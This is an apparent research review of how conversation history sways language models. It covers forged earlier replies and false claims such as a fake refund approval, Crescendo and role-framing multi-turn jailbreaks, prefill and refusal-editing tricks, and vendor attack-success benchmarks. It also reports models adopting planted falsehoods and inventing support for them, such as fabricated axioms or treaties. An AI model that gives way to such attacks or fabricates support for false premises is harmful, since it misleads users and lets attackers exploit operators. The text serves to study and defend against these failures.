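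Replies that adopted a falsehood had an average severity of about 4.7 out of 5 in both models. Under the override, 91% of Gemini's replies and 73% of GLM's received the top score, meaning the model invented support for the falsehood, such as new mathematical axioms or historical treaties. The application stores these inventions with the rest of the conversation, so later turns contain more false material than the attacker supplied.

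Because sessions ended at turn 15, those that first adopted the false premise at turn 13 or later had almost no time to recover, which inflates the number that never did. The limit also means nobody knows how many of the recovered sessions would have relapsed at turn 20 or 50.

### Sudden adoption and gradual erosion

In most sessions where the model adopted the falsehood, it first did so as soon as the falsehood was introduced, at turn 5. This was true of 86.0% of such sessions for Gemini and 91.8% for GLM. People often picture a multi-turn attack as more gradual, with each message moving the model a little further until it gives way.

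Gemini's hazard of a first adoption was about 45% at turn 5, then averaged roughly 1.4% per turn over the next ten turns, in which 37 of the 273 remaining sessions failed. GLM's hazard fell from about 33% to 0.5%. Much of this drop is due to selection, since most of the combinations of fact and presentation that were going to work had already done so.

These figures suggest a threshold, where a model tends to accept a claim at once or not at all. They are weaker evidence against erosion, because the attacker stopped after one strong attempt, whereas a persistent user can rephrase a claim, add supporting details or return to it later.

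The experiment undermines the idea that a long conversation gives the defender plenty of time to detect an attack. In the refund example, the chatbot accepts the approval in one reply and issues the refund in the next. The remaining turns of such an attack may only exploit an assumption the chatbot has already accepted, so the reply immediately after a new claim deserves the most attention.

The results at the two extremes of the table are better established than the exact differences between rows. In a check at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7, which allow more random word choice, both susceptible models still rejected the forged earlier reply and followed the override. In the middle of the table, however, GLM's adoption rate for the search-result text rose to 100%, and Gemini's rate for the cited paper fell to zero. The check used only two facts and three runs of each, and it appears to count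 one observation per session instead of averaging eleven replies.

### Opinions that shift as text accumulates

Slower changes in a model's position are easier to see when the model faces continued argument over a question without an agreed answer. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position, had them debate, read or do research, then asked again.

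Two measures determined whether a belief had shifted. For the stated belief, the model chose between a supporting and an opposing statement, and a change of side counted as a shift. For behaviour, the model selected an action or a software tool that implied a position, and GPT-5-mini judged which one. For example, a model that chose the statement supporting veganism might then have to choose a restaurant.

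The debate and persuasion sessions covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety-related requests, and lasted up to ten rounds. For reading and research, the questions came from political surveys, and the reading material was up to 80,000 words long. The table shows selected results.

| Activity | Model | Stated belief shifted | Behaviour shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Debate | Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% |
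| Debate | DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% |
| Persuasion using factual information | GPT-5 | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Reading | Grok 4 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Reading | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| Research | GPT-5 | 1.7% | 9.9% |

Tool choices changed along with opinions. During debates, Claude 4 Sonnet's actions changed considerably more often than its stated opinions, so asking the model for its opinion would have missed many of the changes in its behavior.

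In persuasion sessions of two to ten rounds, stated beliefs shifted early and then levelled off, while changes in behaviour kept growing as the conversation went on. This continued change in behaviour is the best evidence here for gradual erosion, and a model's behaviour can include spending money or deleting files.

A shift in this study does not necessarily mean that the model adopted a falsehood. Moral and political questions have no agreed correct answers, and changing position in response to a good argument may be reasonable. A model with little preference between the two sides can also switch by chance. On the safety requests, some of the shifts may have been towards caution, because Claude often refused and so persuaded its opponent that the request could be harmful.

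The reading results are more troubling because nobody was trying to persuade the model. Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most closely related to each survey question, up to 200 at a time, and the shifts did not consistently shrink. They attribute the effect to the broader framing of the text. If they are right, searching for the one sentence that changed a model's position may turn up nothing. The experiment measured beliefs immediately after each activity, so how long the changes last is unknown.

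### False premises in ordinary questions

False premises often enter a conversation without an attacker. People ask questions that take something false for granted, and a model that answers without objecting has accommodated the premise.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested whether a model might be less confident when a question has a false premise, so that a developer could use its confidence as a warning. The test used real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, 500 with a sound premise and 500 with a false one. Each signal was scored by the probability that it ranks a random false-premise question as more suspicious than a random sound one, where 0.5 is chance. Across five models, signals trained on answer confidence scored between 0.50 and 0.58.

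Asking the model directly whether each premise was sound helped only a little. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings averaged 0.93 for questions with sound premises and 0.84 for questions with false ones, so a shop's chatbot with this check would still accept nearly every premise.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites an earlier study of health questions in which models agreed with false claims more often when the question presupposed them more strongly. A customer who takes the refund's approval for granted may therefore be more likely to succeed than one who asks whether it was approved.

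### Models that build on their own early guesses

A model can also supply the false premise itself. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 complete instructions, for tasks such as writing code and solving maths problems, into small pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, the 15 models tested performed 39% worse on average than when they received the full instruction at once.

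Models kept about 95% of their original performance when all the pieces arrived in one message, so dividing the instruction did not by itself cause the drop in performance. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, spreading the instruction over even two turns made the results unreliable.

Laban and Hayashi found that the models often guessed at missing details, offered a complete answer too early and then relied on it. In the code and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. The method may exaggerate this difference, because a conversation stopped as soon as an answer was correct, so a successful first attempt was likely to fall near the end.

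A test of repetition gives more convincing evidence. GPT-4o scored 59.1 when it received the pieces one by one, and 76.6 when a final message then restated them all. It scored 90.9 when the same pieces arrived together at the start. The model had all the correct information in both of the last two cases, so the earlier conversation still lowered its score by about 14 points. Restating the correct information therefore does not fully remove the effect of a mistake already in the history.

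The problem persists in newer models. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.2's average score on four of the tasks fell from 92.7% to 48.5% when the instructions arrived in pieces. They disagree with Laban and Hayashi about the cause. In their view, an early guess is reasonable for a model trained to be helpful, and the trouble begins when the model treats the user's next fragment as confirming that guess. The simulated users made this worse by not correcting wrong assumptions.

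This explanation fits the way an unchallenged claim becomes settled, but with the roles reversed. Here the model makes the claim and treats the user's silence as agreement. But the explanation cannot account for everything. By the last turn, the user has supplied all the details, and a model using only those details should do about as well as it does with the complete instruction.

Models also rely on their earlier replies in real conversations. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used another model to examine 729 GPT-5.2 replies in 150 conversations from a public collection of chats. In 14.3% of turns and 39% of conversations, it found errors or unwanted habits carried over from earlier replies. The most common problem was that GPT-5.2 continued with an earlier assumption or task after the user had changed the request. In 27 turns, GPT-5.2 repeated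 a made-up fact from an earlier reply.

Huang and colleagues then regenerated the replies in the three most common categories after replacing the model's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. The problem disappeared in every case. They take this as evidence that the content of the earlier replies causes the problem, rather than the length of the conversation. But the test partly guarantees this result, because a reply cannot carry over a mistake from text that has been removed.

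Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, compared the probabilities that the small model Qwen3-8B gave to possible next words after it received an instruction in pieces over a conversation and after it received the complete instruction at once. Replacing the model's earlier replies with neutral acknowledgements of equal length brought the two sets of probabilities closer together. Since the length and the user's messages stayed the same, something in what the model had said must have caused part of the difference.

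Training can reduce the effect considerably. Lin and colleagues taught the model to answer a piecemeal conversation as it would answer the complete instruction, which raised its score on piecemeal maths problems from 65.9 to 82.5. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) used a similar method to bring several small open models to between 92% and 100% of their single-turn performance. Both methods teach a model to rely on what the user has said over the whole conversation. This is right when the user is honest, but neither method gives the model a reason to doubt a customer who falsely claims to have a manager's approval.

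Reviewing the conversation with a second model has a similar weakness. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), a separate model worked out what the user wanted before the assistant replied. When this reviewer saw the assistant's earlier replies, it could pick up the same misunderstandings, and on two of three tasks the results were worse than with no reviewer. Telling it to ignore those replies did not solve the problem. Hiding them and rebuilding the request from the user's messages recovered much of the lost performance, but in the refund conversation the false claim came from the user's messages.

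## Experiments that change the earlier turns and keep the last message fixed

To find out why the shop's chatbot paid the refund at turn 4, a tester could delete the manager's approval from the chatbot's overview and replay the conversation with the customer's last message unchanged. If the chatbot reliably pays in the original version and reliably asks for proof in the edited one, the deleted line caused the payment.

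In the notation used earlier, the replay compares M(H, m) with M(H′, m), where H′ is the edited history. The model keeps no memory between runs, so only the history differs, and any difference in the replies beyond chance comes from the edit. An attack success rate cannot show whether the earlier turns influence the last reply. A multi-turn attack also differs from a single-turn attack in its wording, its number of attempts and its ability to adapt to the replies, so it may succeed more often even if the earlier turns have no such influence.

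A message can lose its meaning when the history changes. For example, "Go ahead" is a request for a refund only if an earlier turn mentioned one. A model that does nothing when the history is shortened may therefore be failing to interpret the message rather than being cautious.

### A harmful request after an altered history

Li, Zhang and colleagues applied this method to jailbreaks in a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper on state-dependent failures. In their attack, a helper model gives the target a role that makes a harmful request look legitimate, then adapts its messages to the target's replies for up to seven turns. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning full compliance, counted as a safety failure. On 50 harmful requests, failure rates ranged from 74.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

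To find out whether the history caused the compliance, they kept the final request fixed and altered what came before it in several ways:

- They shuffled the earlier turns without changing their content.
- They cut each earlier turn to its first 50% or 30%.
- They deleted everything except the last one or two turns.
- They inserted a refusal at the beginning, middle or end.
- They replaced the first turn with a firm refusal.

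Compliance fell each time. The shuffled version is the most informative because it changed only the order of the text. The cuts are harder to interpret because they remove information the model may need to carry out the request. Keeping the last two turns produced less compliance than keeping only the last one, which is odd if every turn simply added pressure to comply. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the middle turns become noise without the opening that gave them their purpose. Refusals had the strongest effect near the end of the history or in place of the first turn.

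If the test began with conversations in which the attack had worked, part of the fall in the score could be a selection effect. Any disturbance, even a harmless one, would tend to lower the score because it was already near its maximum. Replaying some conversations unedited, or with an irrelevant edit, would show how large this effect is, but Li, Zhang and colleagues list neither as a condition.

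In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, a study of ordinary tasks such as coding and maths, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared edited conversations with unedited replays. They took 40 conversations with the open model Qwen3-14B, replaced one earlier reply at a time with a neutral acknowledgement, and let the model continue. The edited versions scored 0.085 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the unedited replays, so the history itself had an effect in that setting. But the researchers also repeated 60 of their most influential edits, chosen from all five models in the study. Only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs, even at temperature 0, so a single replay is weak evidence about any one conversation.

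### What happened when parts of the attack were missing

Li, Zhang and colleagues also removed one component of the attack at a time, testing on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, with a second set of 100 harmful requests. Removing the accumulated history lowered the failure rate by 25.5 percentage points, and removing the initial role framing lowered it by 17.8. Removing any one of the other three, which soften the request's wording or keep the model from reverting to refusals in later turns, lowered it by 11.6 to 19.7 points.

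The complete attack succeeded on 94.0% of the requests in this set when tested on this model. Measured from that baseline, about 68% of the requests still succeeded without any history. That version kept the role, the softened wording and the repeated attempts, which were evidently enough in most cases, but adding history made the attack considerably stronger.

The separate losses cannot be added up to give each component's share of the total, because the components overlap. Removing retries, for example, also changes the history by leaving more refusals in it. The role framing appears in every message of the attack, so removing it does not isolate the effect of the first turn.

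When the target refuses, the testers replace the refusal in the history with a harmless substitute before the next turn, which some real attackers cannot do. For example, a customer whose conversation is stored on the shop's server cannot change it directly. Some chat services let users edit an earlier message and send it again, which removes the refusal that followed. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), which introduced a gradual jailbreak called Crescendo, used this feature in ChatGPT and Gemini. The attacker is the user in all these tests, so the tests do not measure the risk to other people's sessions.

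### The same design on newer models

The five models in the 2026 conference study all date from 2024, and no one appears to have directly repeated its history test on current models. The closest substitute is *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026), a November study of everyday hazards in conversations with pictures. It has no attacker, but it keeps the last request fixed and edits one earlier user message.

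Deng and colleagues made 60 pairs of conversations in which an earlier statement by the user differs, but the final request, the pictures and the assistant's earlier replies stay the same. In one pair, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres, and the user has given the vehicle's height as either 2.26 or 2.00 metres. The researchers ran each version three times on four models. The table shows how often each model supported the user's plan.

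| Model | Plan supported when the danger was present | Plan supported when the edit removed the danger | Objections that turned into support after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% | 69.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% | 82.8% |

The assistant's earlier replies might hint at the danger, so half of the pairs used neutral acknowledgements instead. The edit still raised support by 57 to 66 points in those pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 judged all the replies, including its own, but a bias towards one model could hardly explain such large differences in all four models.

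The models were right to change their answers, since a lower vehicle does fit. But their only evidence for the height was the user's statement, just as the shop chatbot's only evidence for the manager's approval is the customer's statement. This suggests that better models will not solve the problem by paying closer attention to the history, because that attention makes false statements in the history effective.

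Results from newer models also complicate the finding that earlier refusals protect against later requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave nine models the same 60 small requests after different openings. All nine complied less often when they had first answered a harmless question than when the request came at the start of a conversation. When they had first refused something unrelated, seven complied less often than at the start of a conversation, and the two largest Opus models complied more often. Every model complied more often when it had just refused a larger version of the same request than after the harmless question or the unrelated refusal.

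The likely reason is that a small request looks like a concession after a large one, a bargaining tactic that also works on people. Li, Zhang and colleagues inserted their refusals into conversations that led up to one fixed harmful request, so the user never appeared to be conceding anything. The effect of a refusal therefore depends on what the user asks next, and developers can't count on one early refusal to protect the rest of the session.

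### The refusal direction

Li, Zhang and colleagues also looked for the change inside the model. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state (4,096 numbers in Llama 3 8B), and updates the list at each layer. In open models, researchers can read these numbers and look for patterns that accompany a behaviour.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) introduced the pattern used here. It averages the hidden states for many harmful instructions, averages those for many harmless ones, and subtracts:

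r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

The result r is a candidate refusal direction. The calculation gives one candidate for each combination of layer and token position, using several token positions. The method keeps the candidate that best controls refusals. Removing it should stop refusals, adding it should cause them, and neither should change much else in the model's behaviour.

A projection measures how far a hidden state h extends along this direction:

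projection = (h · r) / ‖r‖

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and ‖r‖ is the length of r. For example, if hidden states have only two entries, and the harmful average is (5, 2) and the harmless average is (1, 2), then r is (4, 0), with a length of 4. A hidden state of (3, 7) has a projection of 12/4 = 3. Its second entry has no effect because the two averages do not differ there.

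In this example, the harmless average has a projection of 1, so a projection of zero has no special meaning. A projection is informative only when compared with the projections of other texts.

In Llama 3 8B, the projection at the final layer was 2.35 when the model received the harmful request directly. It was 0.13 after the first turn of the attack, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third. About 94% of the total drop was between the direct request and the first turn.

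However, the last message changes in this measurement. The score of 2.35 is for the original request, and the score of 0.13 is for a conversation that opens with different wording and a role. Neither has earlier turns, so the large drop shows the effect of the new opening message rather than of accumulated history. Only the small declines afterwards could come from the history, and the newest message changed there too.

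An extra turn does not produce such a drop by itself. *ALTSTEER* (2026) placed one harmless exchange on the same topic before an unchanged harmful request. The refusal-related signal it measured was active for 93.0% of the requests when they were sent alone and 89.5% when they followed the exchange. This signal differs from the one in Llama 3 8B, so the sizes of the drops are not directly comparable, but the result suggests that the effect depends mainly on the content of the opening turn.

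### Microsoft's test with the same final reply

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) took five conversations in which Crescendo had obtained a harmful reply. They fed each reply back to the model unchanged, first with only the last turn, then with the last two turns, and so on up to the whole conversation. A small classifier, trained on single-turn examples, used the model's hidden states to classify each token of the reply as harmful or harmless.

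The classifier labelled a smaller share of tokens harmful as the model received more of the conversation, although the reply never changed. In four of the five conversations, adding the second-to-last turn sharply reduced the share. The results were similar for Llama 3 8B and for a version with circuit breakers, which are extra training meant to interrupt harmful output. In earlier work, that training had reduced the average success rate of single-turn attacks to 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2% of the time against the version with circuit breakers, compared with 64.2% against the ordinary model.

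Bullwinkel and colleagues also put the whole history into a single user message, which removed the labels marking the model's own replies but barely changed the classifier's results. Hiding the content of the earlier replies made the final reply look more harmful in some conversations and had much less effect in others. At least in these small models, the content of the history mattered more than the role it appeared under. This is a problem for applications that rely on role labels to limit the influence of user text.

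The study covers only five conversations, all successful attacks. Its classifier was almost perfect on single-turn examples, but Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that it may respond to some other difference between those examples and long conversations.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in the internal representations of Google's Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. After a few turns of a conversation in which the model talked about being conscious, the direction still worked for basic science questions but had reversed for questions about the model's own experience. A direction found with single prompts may therefore mean something else by turn 3. The reversal also occurred when the researchers replayed a script that Gemma had not written, so a forged history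 can change a model's internal state much as a real one does.

The position at which researchers measure also matters. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied an attack in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. In the smallest model tested, refusals fell from 100% to 3%, but the internal sign of harmfulness at the end of the user's prompt did not change, because the model computes it before reaching the forged words. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusal involves more than one direction, so other parts of the model may still promote refusal when the projection onto one direction is near zero.

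### One sudden shift or slow erosion

Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the attack's effect comes from its opening. In their account, the role framing moves the model from refusing to complying in a single step, and later turns keep it there as the model builds on its own compliant replies. They support this with the projections and a two-dimensional t-SNE map of hidden states, in which the first step is long and the later ones are short. However, t-SNE does not preserve distances, so the length of a step on the map is poor evidence of how much the hidden states changed.

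Their ablation fits this account less well. Removing the history weakened the attack more than removing the role did, although the role was present throughout. Late refusals also reduced compliance, which suggests that later turns can reverse the outcome as well as maintain it.

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* gives the competing account, in which each turn brings the model a little closer to the forbidden content. It compares Crescendo to the sales technique of getting agreement to something small before asking for more. It also reports an early test with a fixed last message, using a three-turn conversation about swearing and the older model Llama 2 70B. The estimated chance of compliance was 99.9% after both earlier turns and 17.3% without the first. When the model's previous reply was revealed one sentence at a time, the chance of compliance rose as sentences accumulated, and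 it still reached 100% without the most influential sentence, so the opening may not be as decisive as that single example suggests.

Microsoft's internal measurements also include one sharp drop, but they do not settle the question because the drop came from a different turn. Bullwinkel and colleagues added turns backwards from the end, so their drop came from the turn just before the last message. In the other study, the opening turn had the outsized effect.

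The effect appears more gradual in longer conversations. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the share of safe replies began to fall around the third or fourth turn and then declined more slowly. Late in the conversations, the simulated user's messages became less harmful, but the share of safe replies did not recover. This suggests that the earlier turns have a lasting effect, though according to the paper, the results do not prove that accumulated context is the only cause.

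The two accounts may even describe the same process. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the text before a question as evidence for or against a way of behaving. The evidence adds up in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the behaviour occurs divided by the probability that it does not. Suppose the log-odds of compliance start at −6 and rise by 2 with every turn. The probability of compliance then goes

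0.2%, 2%, 12%, 50%, 88%, 98%

Every turn has added the same amount of evidence, but an observer would see the model refuse almost everything for two turns and give way over the next two. Their formula closely predicted how Llama 3.1 8B took on an undesirable personality as the number of examples in its context grew (a correlation of 0.98 on data held back from the fit). A sudden change in behaviour, such as the immediate adoption of planted premises, is therefore compatible with a slow accumulation of evidence.

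To help distinguish erosion from a sudden shift, a tester could copy the conversation after each turn, add the same harmful request to each copy, and measure the log-odds that the model complies. Roughly equal increases across turns would favour erosion, while one large increase followed by little change would favour a sudden shift. Adding the request only to copies keeps it out of the conversation being measured.

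A stronger test would swap turns. In one version, the tester keeps the opening turn and replaces the later ones with neutral text of the same length. In another, the tester replaces the opening with neutral text and keeps the later turns. If the opening causes most of the compliance, compliance should stay nearly as high in the first version and disappear in the second. If erosion is responsible, compliance should rise with the number of original turns kept, regardless of which ones they are.

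*The Assistant Axis* (2026) provides partial evidence. It gave models one of 275 roles in the first turn, then asked a fixed set of 440 harmful questions in the second. The further the first reply moved from the model's usual assistant character, the higher the rate of harmful answers tended to be (r = 0.39 to 0.52). The opening had an effect, but this shift accounted for only 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. In separate conversations of up to 15 turns, the latest user message strongly predicted how assistant-like the next reply would be, which suggests that an early shift does not simply persist on its own.

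Changing a single reply can nevertheless have lasting effects. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) replaced one worrying chatbot message in simulated mental health conversations with a safer version. Later replies remained less worrying for the five turns measured, and the effect did not fade significantly.

The single-reply edits by Li, Li and colleagues are evidence against a single decisive turn, at least in ordinary tasks. They selected 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than with the full instructions. In 151 of them, neutralising just one reply improved the result, and in 100 of those 151, more than one reply had this effect. How close a reply was to the end made almost no difference. The results may differ for harmful requests, but nobody seems to have published the same turn-by-turn replacement for jailbreaks on current models.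 That experiment would be the most direct way to settle the dispute.

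## Tests that compare single messages with whole conversations

Replaying edited conversations isolates the effect of the history, but researchers have done it on only a few models, many of them small or old. Security companies test far more models, including the ones businesses buy, but their method is cruder. They attack each model with single messages and separately with conversations, then compare the success rates.

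The largest such test comes from Cisco. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) attacked 15 closed models, which outsiders can reach only through the provider's interface. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in all. They also made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies.

### Fifteen closed models

The table gives the attack success rates for nine of the models.

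| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
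| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

In single-prompt tests alone, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look nearly equal, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. Nova 2 Lite looks among the weakest in single-prompt tests, yet it had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all 15 models.

The two Grok rows are for the same model with reasoning turned on and off. When reasoning is on, the model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Turning it on lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 44.83 points and that of single-prompt attacks by about 10. This is one comparison on one model, so it does not show that reasoning protects models in general. But a developer who turns reasoning off to get faster replies may be doubling the success rate of multi-turn attacks without knowing it.

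Conley and Chang also sorted the multi-turn attacks by strategy. Role-play succeeded most often, at 29.89%, and gradual escalation least often, at 20.04%. The choice of model mattered far more, because the gap between the most and least vulnerable models was 80 to 89 percentage points within each strategy.

Small differences in the multi-turn column mean little. Each model faced about 466 attacks, which gives Claude Opus 4.5 a margin of error of roughly 3 points if the attacks were independent. But the attacks came from only about 97 conversations, and those within one conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the margin is about 6 points. Eight models have multi-turn rates between 7.89% and 16.20%, and the test cannot reliably rank them. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro is much too large to be due to chance.

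### The earlier test of open models

Cisco had published a smaller study of the same kind six months earlier. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts. In the multi-turn tests, an attacker pursued 96 harmful goals with five strategies, in conversations that averaged five to ten turns.

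The average success rate was 13.11% for single prompts and 64.21% for conversations. Google's small Gemma 3 1B had the lowest multi-turn rate, 25.86%, and Mistral Large 2 had the highest, 92.78%. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, but in their table it ranges from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Microsoft's Phi-4.

The researchers attribute the differences to the developers' priorities, because the gaps were widest for companies that leave safety measures to whoever deploys the model. This explanation is a guess based on eight models and the companies' technical reports. Gemma was also by far the smallest model tested, and a model that limited may fail to give a useful harmful answer even when it complies.

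### What the two rates compare

Cisco's 2026 design, which it calls paired, tests the same models with both single prompts and multi-turn attacks. Conley and Chang do not describe matching the harmful goals between the two sets. Hate speech, profanity and specialised advice had the highest success rates among the single prompts. The multi-turn categories with high rates include murder, prompt extraction and forest exploitation.

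The Nova results are good evidence that the two sets differ in more than length. An attacker with several messages can always begin with the best single prompt and, if it fails, continue the conversation. If the goals, opening prompts and way of counting were the same, a longer attack could do worse only by chance, so a fall of more than 30 points has to come from a difference in at least one of these.

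The way successes were counted may explain the difference. Conley and Chang divide successes by attacks, and an average conversation contained about 4.8 attacks. They describe a multi-turn attack as an attempt that can adapt across turns, but they also say that the success label belongs to "attacker-response records", which sounds closer to a single exchange. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 11.16% of the time, or about 0.54 times per conversation. The share of its conversations with at least one success could therefore be anywhere from about 11%, if the successes were bunched together, to about 54%, if they were spread as widely as possible. For Nova 2 Lite, the same calculation gives between 8% and 38%, and the upper figure is above its rate for single prompts.

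The 2025 study has a similar discrepancy. Chang and colleagues report 499 conversations across all models, which would leave about a dozen for each combination of model and strategy. A dozen conversations cannot produce a rate such as 94.78%, so either the percentages must measure something other than conversations, or there were more than 499.

The tests also differ in how many tries the attacker gets. A single-message test ends after one reply, while an attacker in a conversation can read a refusal, rephrase the request and try again.

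Each extra reply also gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly marks 2% of harmless replies would report about 18% of harmless ten-turn conversations as successful attacks, if its errors were independent. In the 2025 study, GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model, wrote the attacks and decided whether they had worked. The 2026 study reused labels from Cisco's existing testing process without rechecking them, and it does not report how often human reviewers agreed with them.

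Both studies mostly measure the models alone. Conley and Chang left out system prompts, content filters and other controls a finished product would have. Some provider filters may have been active anyway. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley say in their announcement of Cisco's public leaderboard that certain cloud services apply filters testers cannot turn off. Conley and Chang also warn that their prompts may under-represent failures involving tools or a lot of context. The shop's refund is that kind of failure, so both studies provide little evidence of how often a false approval would lead to a refund.

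Cisco sells defences against these attacks. In its blog post on the 2026 results, it argues that protection has to move outside the model and says the findings can inform its product, AI Defense. Chang and colleagues ran the earlier test with part of that product and recommend third-party filters. Independent tests are desirable because Cisco has an interest in showing how models behave without filters, although a company trying to exaggerate the danger of conversations would be unlikely to draw attention to Amazon's results.

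Conley and Chang recommend a manual review of any model whose failure rates in the two tests differ by more than 15 points. This threshold is a poor guide when the two tests use different attacks. It flags Nova 2 Lite, which resisted multi-turn attacks best, and it would pass a model that failed 60% of the time in both tests.

### More history or more attempts

Multi-turn attacks may succeed more often simply because they give an attacker more chances, up to ten in a ten-turn conversation, with the accumulated history having little to do with it. *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than You Think* (2025) reached roughly this conclusion, finding that multi-turn jailbreaks were about equivalent to repeated single-turn attacks after accounting for what an attacker learns from refusals.

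Cisco's figures fit this objection surprisingly well. If a single prompt succeeds with probability p, the formula for repeated attempts gives the number of independent tries needed to reach a rate P:

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

For GPT-5.4, the single-message success rate p is 2.74% and the multi-turn rate P is 24.68%, so an attacker would need to send about 10 unrelated prompts (n), each in a new conversation, to match the multi-turn rate. The number is about 5 for Claude Opus 4.5, 7 for Gemini 3 Pro and 5 for Grok with reasoning off. For four of the eight open models, it is between 11 and 15, somewhat more than the number of turns in their conversations.

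The calculation favors the objection because it treats every attempt as independent. If some goals fail whatever the wording, repeated tries succeed less often than the formula predicts. The calculation also assumes that the two sets of attacks were equally difficult. It still shows that a ninefold increase is not, on its own, evidence that the earlier turns weakened the model.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested an attacker that remembered earlier replies and changed its approach, while the model under attack received each message as a new interaction. Across 21 scenarios with AI agents, the first message succeeded 0% to 1% of the time. Over 15 rounds, the rate rose to between 8.3% and 19.0%. Because earlier turns could not influence the model, the whole increase came from more attempts and a better-informed attacker.

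Even the attacker's adaptation may have contributed little. A constant success rate of 0.6% to 1.4% per round, close to the rate for the first message, would produce the same totals over 15 independent rounds. To separate the effect of adaptation from that of repeated attempts, the experiment would need an attacker that made 15 attempts without reading the replies.

A test from June 2026 suggests that reading the model's replies helps an attacker. AI4I (2026) made roughly 50,000 attempts against recent Claude models with fixed techniques, such as encodings and standard role-play, and no more than 0.2% of them worked. Almost all of the confirmed jailbreaks came from an attacker model that rewrote its prompt after each refusal, usually within the first one or two rewrites. Further rewriting added little, so these results don't support the idea that a model wears down over a long exchange.

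The measured advantage of multi-turn attacks can depend heavily on the single-turn attack chosen for comparison. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* (2025), a security vendor's test on the day of the model's release, reports that plain harmful requests succeeded 4.3% of the time, single-turn jailbreak strategies 61.0%, and multi-turn ones 78.5%. The multi-turn rate is about 18 times the rate for plain requests but only 1.3 times the rate for single-turn jailbreaks, so comparing multi-turn attacks with plain requests mostly measures the effect of a more elaborate attack rather than the effect of using several turns.

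*MultiBreak* (2026) has a fairer design. It uses the same harmful goals in both formats, generates adversarial prompts specifically for the single-turn tests, and allows one attempt at each. Conversations still succeeded more often. The comparison remains uneven, however, because one attempt can include six messages in a conversation but only one in the single-turn format.

The success rate for a whole conversation also doesn't show at which turn the attack worked. In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that after training that rewarded early success, most of their multi-turn attack's successes came on the first turn. A test that allows five turns would count all of these first-turn successes as multi-turn successes.

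Earlier turns can help an attacker by changing how the model responds, or only by teaching the attacker what to send next. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, found that replaying about half of a successful attack's messages was enough, on average, to get as far as the original, so much of the conversation had apparently served to help the attacker work out what to send.

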